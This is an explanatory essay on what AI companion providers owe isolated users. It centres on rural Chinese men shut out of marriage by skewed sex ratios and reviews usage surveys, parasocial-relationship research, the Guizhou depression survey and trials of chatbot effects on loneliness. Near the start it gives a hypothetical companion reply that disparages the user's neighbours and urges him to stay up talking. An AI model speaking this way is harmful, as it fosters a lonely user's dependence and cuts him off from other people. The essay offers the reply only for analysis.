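# What AI companions owe to isolated and marriage-excluded users

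## AI companions, loneliness and one-sided relationships

An AI companion is an AI system that people use for ongoing, emotionally engaged conversation, as a friend, partner or confidant. Some companies sell apps made only for this, and some people come to use general assistants such as ChatGPT the same way. Many users also have plenty of friends and family, but others have almost nobody, in some cases for demographic reasons. In places where men far outnumber women, a poor rural man may never find a wife, even though he wants to marry and the people around him expect him to.

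Suppose a 38-year-old farmer types late one night that everyone he went to school with has married or moved away, and that the companion is the only one he talks to now. What should the provider, the company that designs and runs the service, build for someone like him? It could foster his dependence on the companion, steer him towards other people, or try to stay neutral between the two.

A provider that wanted to foster dependence might have the system reply: "You don't need them. None of them ever understood you the way I do. Don't go to bed yet." Dependence here means reliance that the user could not reduce without serious distress, or that leaves him with fewer alternatives. The reply encourages both kinds by deepening his bond with the system and disparaging his neighbours.

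A steering reply might be: "I'm glad you told me. You said your cousin is mending his roof on Saturday. Could you go and give him a hand?" The aim is to move him towards contact with other people, which assumes he has a cousin who would like to see him.

A neutral companion is designed to favour neither more use of the companion nor more human contact. It might reply, "That sounds like a long day with nobody to talk to. What's on your mind?" Whether even this reply is neutral is debatable, because its closing question invites another message.

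### Companion apps and general assistants

Researchers disagree on whether design or use makes something a companion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, defines AI companions by design, as chatbots "designed to engage emotionally with users". *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of five companion apps, covers only products that market themselves as companions, though it acknowledges that people use ChatGPT in similar ways. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, define companionship by use, as any socially or emotionally engaged interaction in which the user perceives the chatbot as a personal, human-like partner. The definition by use seems right for the question here, because someone who confides every night in a program sold for office work has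 much the same at stake as someone who pays for a virtual girlfriend.

Design still matters to how users see a chatbot. Microsoft launched XiaoIce, an early companion chatbot, in China in 2014, and the American app Replika followed in 2017. Replika's users choose their companion's name, its appearance and whether it is a friend or a romantic partner. They can talk to it by voice call, and it draws on stored details from earlier conversations. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 101 Replika users and 101 ChatGPT users, all of whom spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot. Participants ranked sixteen roles for it, with 16 as the top rank. ChatGPT users ranked "assistant" highest, at 14.2 on average, with "friend" at 7.2 and "partner" at 2.7. Replika users ranked "friend" highest, at 13.0, with "partner" and "assistant" both at 10.0. "Advisor"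 ranked high in both groups, and an adviser available at any hour is close to being a confidant.

People often move from one use to the other by accident. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a friendship at work, where one colleague mentions something personal, the other responds warmly, and the relationship changes. Similarly, a person who asks an assistant for help with a tense email may start to complain about the colleague it is for, and the assistant may validate the complaint. According to the paper, this is likely because the assistant is available when friends are asleep or busy, and because people can tell it something shameful with little risk of embarrassment or of burdening anyone.

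There is some evidence that people fall in love with an AI without having looked for a companion. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 of the top-ranked posts in a Reddit community for people with AI partners. It classed 10.2% as describing a relationship that grew unintentionally out of practical use, and 6.5% as describing a deliberate search for a companion. Posters named ChatGPT or its maker, OpenAI, as the partner's platform in 36.7% of posts and Replika in 1.6%. This shows that relationships can begin by accident, but it is weak evidence that they usually do. Most posts fell into neither category, a language model classified them, and Replika's users have their own forum, where they may prefer to post.

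The bonds may also differ in depth. In one study, according to a Harvard summary of work by the business-school researcher Julian De Freitas, Replika users rated their companion as closer to them than anyone except a family member. Users of a general assistant ranked the assistant below their human relationships. So a rule that covered only purpose-built apps would miss a lot of companionship, though it might cover more of the intense bonds.

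### How many people use them

The share of people who report using chatbots for companionship or support depends on how the question is worded. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, 4% said they ever used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of adults use chatbots, so roughly one chatbot user in twelve reported using them for companionship.

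Three months later, a survey for the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) classed 27% of US adults who use the internet as companion users, meaning they had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of a list of companionship purposes. The share was 30% among men and 24% among women, and it fell from 38% at ages 30 to 49 to 14% at 65 and over. A third of these users considered their AI a friend, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*. That is about 9% of adults who use the internet, which is much closer to Pew's numbers. The safest estimate of the share of American adults who use AI for continuing companionship seems to be between 4% and 10%.

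People also label their own use inconsistently. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 US users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented personas. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when asked to describe the relationship in their own words. A questionnaire that lets people pick only one reason will therefore miss many of the users who describe the relationship this way.

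Teenagers report more use than adults. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a nationally representative survey of 1,060 American teens in which 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 13% used one daily. Providers' own figures differ because they count conversations or accounts. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that 2.9% of conversations with its assistant Claude are emotional in nature, and Replika's report of more than 40 million users in 2025.

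In the widest recent survey, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital polled more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, November 2026) reported that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Almost half of the Australians who had an AI companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. Those who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers warned that they could not tell whether loneliness led to AI use, AI use led to loneliness, or something else caused both.

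In the same survey, about 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if the remaining 7% all used AI as a companion, they would make up only about a fifth of the 33% who did. Most young companion users therefore have a close in-person friend. The isolated users whose cases raise the hardest questions are a minority, so averages over all users may describe them poorly.

### Loneliness and social isolation

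Loneliness is the gap a person feels between the relationships they have and those they want. Social isolation is having few contacts or ties, whether or not the person minds. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone, and researchers measure them with different instruments.

Researchers usually measure loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a twenty-item questionnaire. Large surveys often use a three-item version: how often do you feel that you lack companionship, how often do you feel left out, and how often do you feel isolated from others? "Hardly ever" scores 1, "some of the time" 2 and "often" 3, so totals run from 3 to 9. All three items measure feelings, including the one about isolation.

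Many researchers measure isolation with the Lubben Social Network Scale. The six-item version has three questions about relatives and the same three about friends: how many the person sees or hears from at least once a month, could talk to about private matters, and could call on for help. Each answer scores from 0 for nobody to 5 for nine or more. A total under 12 out of 30 marks a person as at risk of isolation.

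A 19-year-old student in a shared flat might see a dozen friends a month and have two she could ask for help, but none she could confide in. She is fairly close to a few relatives at home. Her Lubben score might be 15, too high to count as isolated, but she may still answer "often" to every question about loneliness and score 9. A 70-year-old shepherd might have one brother and one old friend, both of whom he sees, trusts and could call on. He scores 1 on each Lubben question, 6 in all, and counts as isolated. If he wants that life, he will score 3 for loneliness, the lowest possible.

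Having no partner is different from being lonely or isolated. Zhang and colleagues' 2025 survey of Character.AI users measured social networks with an adapted Lubben scale. Users with smaller networks were somewhat more likely to name companionship as their main purpose, while single users were slightly less likely to. Being single and having a small network were barely correlated in that sample (−0.11). The sample was American, and single Americans can have active social lives. The finding may not hold in a village where adult social life depends on marriage and in-laws.

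The distinction changes what counts as success. Suppose the farmer talks to his companion every evening for a year, his loneliness score falls from 8 to 5, and his Lubben score stays at 4. The companion has helped him a great deal by the first measure, but he is as isolated as before, and if he breaks a leg there is still hardly anyone to drive him to hospital. There is reason to care about isolation apart from how it feels. *Nearly half of young adults report loneliness in eight-country study* (Parker, 2026) reports strong links between social isolation and both depression and anxiety, though the links don't show which came first.

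### Parasocial relationships

Long before chatbots, people formed attachments to figures who could not know them. In *Mass Communication and Para-Social Interaction* (1956), the social scientists Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl described how radio and television audiences came to feel that they knew announcers, quizmasters and interviewers personally. The performer looks into the camera, chats as if to one person, pauses for replies, and returns at the same time each week. The viewer supplies the replies and, over months, builds up a sense of shared history that the performer does not have. Horton and Wohl called this "intimacy at a distance". In the sense derived from their work, a parasocial relationship is a lasting one-sided bond with a media figure or character who does not know the person.

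They thought that for most people such bonds were a harmless addition to ordinary social life, but they worried about people who used them as a substitute for it. They also noticed that broadcasters had begun to make programmes for the lonely. Their example was *Lonesome Gal*, an American radio show in which an anonymous woman addressed each male listener as her sweetheart, fussed over how tired he must be and talked as though they were alone together. Men wrote to her in great numbers, and some proposed marriage. Some seventy years ago, then, there was already a companion product for isolated men, although its host could not hear them.

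Half a century later, psychologists tested whether bonds of this kind benefit the people who have them. In *Social Surrogacy* (2009), Jaye Derrick, Shira Gabriel and Kurt Hugenberg proposed the social surrogacy hypothesis, that favourite television programmes can provide an experience of belonging. In the first of their four studies, students reported that they turned to favourite programmes when lonely and felt less lonely while watching. On its own, this study shows only what the students believed about themselves.

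In the second study, the researchers manipulated the need to belong by having some participants write about a fight with someone close to them, which tends to stir up fears of rejection, while others wrote about something neutral. Each participant then wrote about either a favourite programme or watching whatever happened to be on, and the researchers measured how long they dwelt on it. Those who had recalled a fight lingered over the favourite programme but not over the other kind of viewing. In the third study, recalling a fight normally worsened mood, self-esteem and feelings of rejection. Writing about a favourite programme protected people from these effects, but writing about other viewing did not. In the fourth study, thoughts of loneliness and exclusion came less readily to mind after people had written about a favourite programme.

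The experiments are persuasive because they included a comparison with other viewing. If television merely distracted people, any programme would have had the same effect. But the studies tracked effects over minutes, in students, and the manipulation required every participant to have someone close to fight with. They show that a one-sided bond can soften a passing threat to belonging in people who already have close relationships. They could not test whether it can help a man who has had no close relationship for ten years.

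### A character that answers

Horton and Wohl's account of the parasocial bond only partly fits an AI companion. They held that the bond was one-sided, controlled by the performer and "not susceptible of mutual development". A companion's replies, however, depend on what the user has just written. It can also retrieve what he wrote last month, so a conversation on Tuesday can take up the operation his mother had on Monday. A system that holds a year of his confidences is poorly described as a character who "does not know the person". An app can also send the first message of the day, which no newsreader does for an individual viewer.

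Users shape their companion's character, but the provider has the final control and can alter or withdraw it overnight. Manoli and colleagues recount that when OpenAI retired its GPT-4o model in August 2025, complaints from users were so widespread that the company temporarily brought it back. A couple in difficulty can talk to each other, whereas these users had to petition a company. In the Reddit community that Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied, about one post in six concerned coping with model updates and loss.

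Most people assume that the user also has more at stake than the companion. A friend who listens gives up an evening, can take offence and may need help in return. Nobody has shown that an AI companion gives anything up. But in Manoli and colleagues' survey, 27.7% of Replika users believed that some AI is already sentient, compared with 8.9% of ChatGPT users. If these users were right, the relationship would be less one-sided than it looks, but also more troubling.

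A companion and its user both take part in the conversation, but the relationship is one-sided in who controls it and, probably, in who has anything to lose. Under the surrogacy hypothesis, a companion could both help and harm a lonely person. If thinking about a television programme for a few minutes can blunt rejection, a character that responds to the person's own troubles ought to do it better. But a programme ends after an hour, and the viewer has to find something else to do. A conversation with a companion has no set end, and a surrogate good enough to relieve the discomfort of loneliness might also remove the motivation to go out and find somebody.

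### Compensation and displacement

Two hypotheses make predictions based on these considerations. The compensation hypothesis is that people use a companion to meet social needs that the people available to them do not meet. If this is right, people with the weakest human ties should use companions most, and they should become less lonely while their contact with other people holds steady or even grows. The hypothesis would also predict that taking the companion away would only make them lonelier.

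The displacement hypothesis holds that, because time and attention are limited, users give the companion hours and effort that would otherwise have gone to people. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study that followed Character.AI users for about a year, describes a chain in which heavier use leaves less time with others, which in turn lowers well-being. On this view, human contact should recover if the companion is taken away.

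The dispute is older than chatbots. In 1998 Robert Kraut, who also worked on that study, and his colleagues reported in *Internet Paradox* that the more people in 73 newly connected households used the internet, the less they talked with their families and the lonelier they grew. When his team went back to them a few years later, most of the harm had faded. The early effects of a new technology may not predict its later effects.

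A single survey can rarely separate the two hypotheses, because both predict that lonely people will tend to be heavy users. Gallup's correlation, for example, fits either one. Both can also be true. Someone may start using an AI companion because nobody is around, come to find it easier than people, and then turn down an invitation they would once have accepted. Shi and colleagues expect a similar pattern, in which each good experience with the AI makes people more likely to choose it again and makes human company, with its delays and moods, seem harder to put up with.

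Isolated users also have little human contact for a companion to displace. Suppose the farmer spends 14 hours a week with his companion and used to spend 3 hours a week with other people. Displacement can account for at most 3 of the 14 hours, or about a fifth; the rest came from television, sleep or idle time. A student who spends 30 hours a week with other people could lose 14 of them to a companion and still have 16. The farmer has fewer hours to lose, but losing them would leave him with nobody.

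An AI companion can displace time that users already spend with people, as well as the effort they would have put into meeting someone new. For a man who hopes to marry, the second loss may be larger, though its size depends on whether there was anyone for him to meet.

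## How sex ratios shut some people out of marriage

Whether there was anyone for the farmer to meet depended partly on how many men and women lived around him. The sex ratio at birth is the number of boys born for every 100 girls, normally about 106. The adult sex ratio is the number of men for every 100 women in some age range, usually the ages at which people marry. The two ratios can differ greatly in any one place because adults move.

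A marriage squeeze is a shortage of potential spouses for one sex, caused by a population's make-up and marriage customs. The imbalance is greater among people still looking for a spouse than among all adults. *Marriage Squeeze, Never-Married Proportion, and Mean Age at First Marriage in China* (Jiang, Feldman and Li, 2013) gives the example of a market with 120 men and 100 women. After 80 couples marry, 40 men and 20 women remain, or two men for every woman, and after 99 couples marry, 21 men and one woman remain.

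### Why the shortage falls on poor rural men

In rural China a son traditionally continues the family line and supports his parents in old age. Once parents could learn the sex of a fetus, some aborted girls. The one-child policy made each child's sex matter more, because it limited urban couples to one child and rural couples to two at most. For the year 2000, Jiang and colleagues use ratios of 107 boys per 100 girls among first births, 152 among second births and 159 among later ones. Most parents apparently left the sex of their first child to chance and intervened in later births. *High sex ratios in rural China* (Zhou and Hesketh, 2017) gives male shares of births that work out to a national ratio of about 108 in 1982, a peak of about 122 in 2005 and about 113 by 2015.

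Women also leave the countryside for the cities. They made up nearly half of the 260 million people who had moved, and many of them marry in the city and stay there, whereas male migrants typically come home. Zhou and Hesketh think that in the poorest villages this contributes more to the shortage of women than sex selection does.

A third cause is marrying up, the custom of women marrying men of higher status. It leaves the poorest men with nobody to marry, and did so long before there was a surplus of men, according to *How marital events explain the suicide rate among Chinese*. It also leaves highly educated women with few men they would consider. In Sixth Tone's *Singled Out* (2026), Fang Min describes a map of China on which single men predominate in poor inland provinces such as Guizhou and Gansu, and single women in the richest urban regions. Fang's team modelled a China in which the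 gaps between men and women in education, occupation and migration had stayed as they were in 2000. In the model, the share of people still single at 45 fell by about 30% for women but only 12% for men. This suggests that the mismatch explains much of women's singlehood, while men's is due more to other causes, including the shortage of women.

The groom's family also has to pay a bride price. Jiang and colleagues report that marriage costs had reached dozens of times the yearly income of parents who farm. Many young men leave after middle school to earn the money in a city, where their lack of schooling keeps their wages low. By the time they have saved enough, they may be past the usual age for marrying, and an older groom has to pay more. Zhou and Hesketh found that parents with two sons usually tried to make sure at least one could marry, often by giving him most of the land and leaving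 his brother destitute.

As a result, men with less education are much more likely to have no wife. In the 2010 census, 37.9% of illiterate men aged 40 to 44 had no wife, compared with 8.7% of men with primary schooling and 2.8% of those who had finished junior middle school. Schooling and money do much to determine which men go without a wife, though the sex ratio sets how many must do so.

South Korea and India have also had too many male births, without a one-child policy like China's. South Korea's sex ratio at birth peaked at around 116 boys per 100 girls in 1990 and returned to normal by about 2007. That doesn't help the men born before then, and a boy born in 1990 is now 36. In India the bride's family has traditionally paid a dowry, so a shortage of women might at first only lower dowries. Caste also divides the Indian marriage market into many smaller ones, some of which could have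 a much worse shortage of women than the country as a whole. So the Chinese findings below may not apply to Indian villages.

### The arithmetic of a closed market

In Guizhou, a poor province in south-west China, there were an estimated 118 men for every 100 women at ages 20 to 40 in 2015. If every woman married, nobody had more than one spouse, and nobody married into or out of the area, 18 of every 118 men, or 15%, would have no wife. Some estimates for rural parts of the province run as high as 150 men for every 100 women, which would leave a third of the men unmarried.

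These shares are minimums, because some women don't marry. If 90 of every 100 women marry, the share of men without a wife rises to 24% at a ratio of 118 men per 100 women and to 40% at a ratio of 150.

When men outnumber women, better courtship cannot reduce the minimum number of men who stay unmarried. ChinaFile's *“The Dating Game” in China* (2025) is an interview with the director of a documentary about bachelors at a dating boot camp in Chongqing. If coaching helps one of them marry a woman who would otherwise have married someone else, he gains a great deal, but the number of unmarried men stays the same. Coaching adds a marriage only if the woman would otherwise have stayed single.

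In some places, there are hardly any unmarried women in their thirties. Zhou and Hesketh obtained counts of unmarried residents from the leaders of 36 villages in Guizhou. At ages 20 to 24, there were 1,986 unmarried men and 1,010 unmarried women. At 30 to 34 there were 468 men and 35 women, and at 35 to 39 there were 302 men and 4 women. If all four of those women married men their own age from these villages, 298 of the men would still be single. If an AI companion taught all 302 men how to talk to women, it would mostly affect which of them married rather than how many.

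Real marriage markets are open, so men can marry younger women, divorced women or women from elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues cite a simulation in which the age gap between spouses widens to eight years by 2050. In that simulation, the share of men who never marry stays near 5%, even with 15% more men than women. But they warn that men who look for wives in younger generations make the squeeze worse for the men of those generations.

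Bringing in wives from elsewhere moves the shortage to other places and can do serious harm. *China's shrinking marriage market, gender imbalance fuels cross-border matchmaking scams* (IANS, 2026) describes a trade that exploits both vulnerable women and desperate bachelors. *When millions of rural Chinese men are desperate for a wife* (Wong) links the shortage to the abduction and trafficking of women. A provider that encouraged the farmer to keep looking for a wife would have to consider where she might come from and whether she had any choice.

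A skewed sex ratio doesn't limit friendship the way it limits marriage. If two of the 302 bachelors become friends, a third can still befriend them both. Friends do compete for each other's time, but a man can have several, and the more unmarried men a district has, the more potential friends each of them has. The obstacles to friendship are social. According to Zhou and Hesketh, unmarried men in these villages come to have little in common with peers absorbed in family life, and their social networks shrink.

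So a companion that steers the farmer towards friends is much more likely to succeed than one that steers him towards marriage, though friends won't give him everything he wanted from a wife and children. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *WORRIES OF OLD-AGE SUPPORT FOR PARENTS AND THEMSELVES*, surveyed 359 older unmarried sons from rural China, aged 28 to 51. About 53% worried about who would support them in old age, and 55% worried about support for their parents. Men with sisters worried less about both, so relatives other than a wife seem to ease these worries.

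### The Guizhou survey

The best evidence on how these men fare comes from Zhou and Hesketh's survey in Guizhou in late 2015. They randomly chose two counties from those with at least 150 men for every 100 women, then six townships in each county and four villages in each township, 48 villages in all. Their team spent three or four days in each village and visited men aged 20 to 40 at home. Only about 20 men refused.

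The researchers counted any man aged 30 or over without a partner as "never-married", because people in such areas generally regard him as unmarriageable. They compared 957 of these men with 535 married men of the same age and with two groups of men in their twenties. The men filled in a 21-question depression inventory, scored from 0 to 63, and standard questionnaires on self-esteem and aggression.

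| | Never-married, 30–40 | Married, 30–40 | Unpartnered, 20–29 | Partnered, 20–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of men | 957 | 535 | 382 | 394 |
| Moderate or severe depression | 38.5% | 21.5% | 19.9% | 21.0% |
| Low self-esteem | 32.5% | 15.5% | 15.0% | 14.4% |
| Would like to kill themselves, or would if they had the chance | 11.0% | 3.2% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Primary schooling or less | 57.8% | 20.7% | 7.4% | 11.7% |
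| Household poorer than others nearby | 46.4% | 18.8% | 32.9% | 19.8% |

About one never-married man in nine said he would like to kill himself or would do so given the chance, more than three times the rate among married men. Never-married men also scored higher on aggression, though the villages had very little violence. Among men without partners, each older age group was more depressed and had lower self-esteem, while married men's scores hardly varied with age.

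### How much poverty and selection explain

The last two rows of the table show that never-married men were much poorer and less educated than married men, and poverty can cause depression whether or not a man is married. Zhou and Hesketh therefore adjusted for education, ethnicity and how wealthy the men thought their households were.

Adjusting for poverty and schooling reduced the difference in depression by only about a tenth. Never-married men averaged 17.2 on the depression inventory and married men 12.3, a gap of 4.9 points that fell to about 4.5 after adjustment. Married men's odds of having any suicidal thoughts were roughly a third of never-married men's, with or without the adjustment. The adjustment did remove about half of the gap in self-esteem.

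The measures were crude, though. Much of the local economy did not use cash, so the researchers asked how well off a household was compared with others nearby and sorted the answers into two groups. They did not adjust for physical illness or disability, either of which could make a man depressed and deter a bride's parents from accepting him.

Men who are already depressed at 22 may be less likely to find a wife, which would be another form of selection. Zhou and Hesketh reply that men in their twenties had similar scores with or without a partner. This is some evidence against selection by temperament. If a third of the young unpartnered men will never marry, and those men were already as depressed as the older bachelors while the rest were like the married men, the whole group would average about 13.9 on the inventory. It actually averaged 12.6. But just over half of the young unpartnered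 men had been to college, compared with 6% of the older bachelors, so they are a poor guide to what the older men were like at 22.

It seems likely that being unable to marry does real harm in these villages, but a single survey can't show how much. Measuring that would take a study that followed the same men from their early twenties. The survey also covered nobody over about 40, and older men may be worse off or may have accepted being single. The researchers suggest loneliness as one reason for the men's distress, along with family pressure, discrimination and sexual frustration, but the questionnaires did not measure loneliness or social contact. A companion might relieve the loneliness, but it probably wouldn't stop families from pressing the men to marry.

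### Forecasts of surplus men

Estimates of China's "surplus men" differ partly because they count different things. Jiang and colleagues cite a forecast of 30 million more men than women aged 20 to 49 by 2025 and 40 million by 2040, and an estimate that China would produce at least 51 million surplus males between 1983 and 2020. Zhou and Hesketh give 20 million extra men of reproductive age by 2020. Wang and colleagues instead repeat an estimate of how many men were unable to marry, which was more than 30 million.

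The newest official figures come from a sample survey of 20.5 million people in November 2025. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué of the 1% National Population Sample Survey in 2025* (2026) puts the population at 717.22 million males and 688.23 million females, a difference of 29 million and a ratio of 104.2 males per 100 females. This difference covers all ages, so it does not confirm the forecast of 30 million, even though the two numbers are close. Boys too young to marry add to it, and elderly women, who outlive men, reduce it. The communiqué does not break down the sexes by age, so it does not show how many extra men there are between 20 and 49. The total does cast some doubt on the largest estimate, 51 million surplus males born since 1983. If all of them were alive today, the rest of the population, mostly people over 42, would need to have about 22 million more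 women than men, which seems high.

Another problem with forecasts of how many men will never marry is that they depend on assumptions about how many women will marry. Jiang and colleagues projected that more than 10% of men reaching 50 in 2044 would never have married, and 13% in 2050. They assumed that women would keep marrying at the rates of 2000, when only about one woman in 300 could expect to stay single for life. Marriage has since declined, from 13.5 million registrations in 2013 to 7.7 million in 2023, according to Global Times' *China registers 3.275 million marriages in H1, down 264,000 year-on-year* (2026). Yicai Global's *New Marriages in China Sink to 18-Year Low in First Nine Months* (2026) reports 4.65 million in the first nine months of 2026, the fewest for that period in 18 years.

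The decline is partly due to smaller generations, and it has not been steady. The number of people marrying for the first time rose by almost 1.3 million in 2025, to 10.4 million, according to Yicai Global's *China's First Marriages Rebound Above 10 Million* (2026). Still, if more women stay single for life, more men will too, and the projections will be too low.

However, a general retreat from marriage might make single life easier to bear. Zhou and Hesketh note that in the United States and Japan, unmarried men have only slightly higher depression scores than married men, partly because people there find it more acceptable to be single. China could end up with more unmarried men than demographers expected, but each could face less stigma. The stigma would probably fade last in remote villages.

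### Whom companion apps reach

In the United States, 4% of men and 4% of women use chatbots for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026). Slightly more women than men use them for emotional support (11% against 8%). Romantic use is more common among men. In Talker Research's *1 in 10 Americans have had a flirty conversation with AI*, a commercial survey of 2,000 adults, 15% of men and 8% of women reported a flirty or romantic conversation with a chatbot. Qian's *Why America Builds AI Girlfriends and China Makes AI Boyfriends* estimates from web traffic that about seven in ten users of the 55 most popular companion platforms worldwide are male.

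Recent Chinese companion apps mostly target women, although China has a surplus of men. Qian reports that the apps' most prominent characters are male and that many product managers target women aged 25 to 35, though good data on actual users are scarce. XiaoIce, an older Chinese chatbot, reportedly had a mostly male audience, which suggests that Chinese men also have some interest in AI companions.

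Demand may be part of the reason. Single people in the big cities are disproportionately educated women, who are quick to try new technology and often know otome games, in which the player courts fictional men. Qian argues that rural bachelors have less money, less exposure to AI and little experience of bonding with fictional characters, and that most of them want a real wife who can bear children. The law also limits supply. I2SC's *AI Girlfriend or AI Boyfriend?* points out that China bans pornography, so developers cannot sell the sexualised girlfriends that attract many men elsewhere. If so, rural men might well want a companion that developers are not allowed to sell.

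The claim that rural men have little exposure to AI is probably becoming outdated. Doubao, a general assistant made by ByteDance, had 382 million monthly users by June 2026, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026), and some of them are probably unmarried farmers. Doubao dropped its companion features in July, when new rules took effect, but men can still confide in a general assistant. The Star's *Women are falling in love with AI. It’s a problem for Beijing* reports that by March 2026 monthly downloads of Xingye and Maoxiang, two of the best-known specialised companion apps, had fallen about 95% from their peak the year before.

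Nobody seems to have published a study of companion use among rural men who are unmarried against their will. Research on Chinese users has looked at other groups. *Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026), for example, is about women who use an AI boyfriend on the social app Soul. Any claim about whether men like the farmer use companions, or what happens to them if they do, is therefore a guess based on other people's experience, mostly that of Americans and young women in Chinese cities.

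### Other kinds of exclusion

A person can be shut out of marriage or company for reasons unrelated to the sex ratio. One respondent told the Imagining the Digital Future Center, "I live a very isolated life due to my health conditions", and relied on AI to meet social needs. More women in the district would not help this person much, but home visits or better transport might. Old people in the Chinese countryside, many of whom married long ago, are often lonely because their children have left for the cities. *Can social support buffer the association between loneliness and hypertension?* cites surveys in which the share who are lonely ranges from 25% to 78%.

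Stigma can also isolate people. *Loneliness as a mediation from social support* names discrimination as a possible cause of loneliness among children with HIV, even though they may have plenty of other children around them. Between a quarter and a third of Chinese men who have sex with men are married to women, according to *Current heterosexual marriage is associated with significantly decreased levels of anxiety symptoms*, and most of them keep their sexuality secret. Chinese law does not let the gay men among them marry a man.

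These causes often combine in one person. When women are scarce, a man with a bad leg or a history of mental illness is likely to be among the last that families consider, though he might have married easily in a district with equal numbers of men and women. But the remedies differ, because people can stop shunning a man with HIV without shunning someone else instead, whereas in a closed marriage market, one bachelor finding a wife can mean that another goes without.

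## Whether companions replace human contact or add to it

An AI companion might take hours that the farmer would have spent with the few people he still sees, or it might fill evenings he would have spent alone. Researchers have studied this with single-session experiments, trials of two to four weeks, and surveys repeated over a year. Companions tend to look worse in the longer studies. However, most of the short studies are experiments, which can show cause and effect, while the year-long ones follow people who chose how much to use a chatbot. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the difference is due to time rather than method.

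### Relief after a session

People seem to feel less lonely just after talking to a companion. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, Julian De Freitas and his colleagues found that a session with a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching YouTube videos. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, a regular AI assistant lowered loneliness only slightly, and the relief came to people who had been lonelier beforehand. Someone who feels lonelier than usual will often feel better an hour later whatever they do, but the people who watched videos had the same chance to return to normal and improved less.

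De Freitas's team attributes the relief mainly to a sense of being heard, which would explain why a fluent assistant that keeps to practical tasks provides so little of it. But the human partner in the comparison was a stranger, according to De Freitas's later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. A close friend might have provided much more relief.

The team also had people use a companion every day for a week. The sessions kept helping throughout the week, but the benefit did not accumulate. If a session takes the farmer's loneliness from 8 to 6 on Monday, he may well be back near 8 on Tuesday evening, when another session will help again. That could still be worth a lot to him, just as painkillers are useful even though they wear off. But the researchers decided how participants spent each session, so nobody in these experiments had to choose between the companion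 and a friend.

### Trials of two to four weeks

Texting with a real person for two weeks eased students' loneliness more than texting with a chatbot. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) describes an experiment with 296 first-semester university students. Some texted every day with a randomly chosen fellow student. Others texted with "Sam", a chatbot the researchers designed to give steady support based on relationship science. The rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, and Sam did no better than the journal, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*.

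Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it, and the students were more likely to respond in kind to a person than to Sam. According to UBC Psychology, the researchers also caution that the chatbot did not make anyone lonelier and seemed to ease bad moods. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas objects that students assigned to chat with another student had first met briefly face to face, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student can also introduce you to other students, which a chatbot cannot do.

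For someone with nobody to text, the comparison with journaling is more relevant, and there Sam and the journal tied. This seems to conflict with De Freitas's finding that a companion beat journaling, but the difference is probably due to timing. Li told 404 Media that people do feel better if you measure their loneliness right after the interaction, whereas the two-week experiment tested for a lasting change.

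De Freitas's review describes a more encouraging trial of this length. Over six weeks, college students who used a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students who received nothing. But the students who received nothing knew it, so expectations may explain some of the difference.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 American adults either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale four times, along with an eighteen-item scale of social health, with items on, for instance, whether they feel they belong in their community. The researchers found no significant overall effect on participants' social health or relationships.

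Guingrich and Graziano did find that people with a stronger desire to connect tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and that those who saw it as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. Loneliness did not predict seeing the chatbot as humanlike, according to the published abstract. A "greater impact" could be good or bad, because their main measure is how far an answer lies from neutral in either direction. A woman who said Replika had helped her marriage a great deal would score the same as one who said it had damaged her marriage badly.

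This trial had little chance of detecting displacement. Both groups gave up ten minutes a day, so any time taken from phone calls to friends would have been the same for the people playing word games. Participants also used the companion for only three and a half hours over 21 days, a total that a man who spends 14 hours a week with his companion would reach within two days.

The largest trial compared different kinds of chatbot use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. They measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence and problematic use, and found no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The first version of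 the paper, from March 2025, did report such effects, so accounts based on it are out of date.

Participants who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, but this finding is only a correlation. A breakup in the second week, for example, could make someone both feel worse and talk to the chatbot more. And since everybody in the trial used ChatGPT, the trial cannot show how they would have fared without it.

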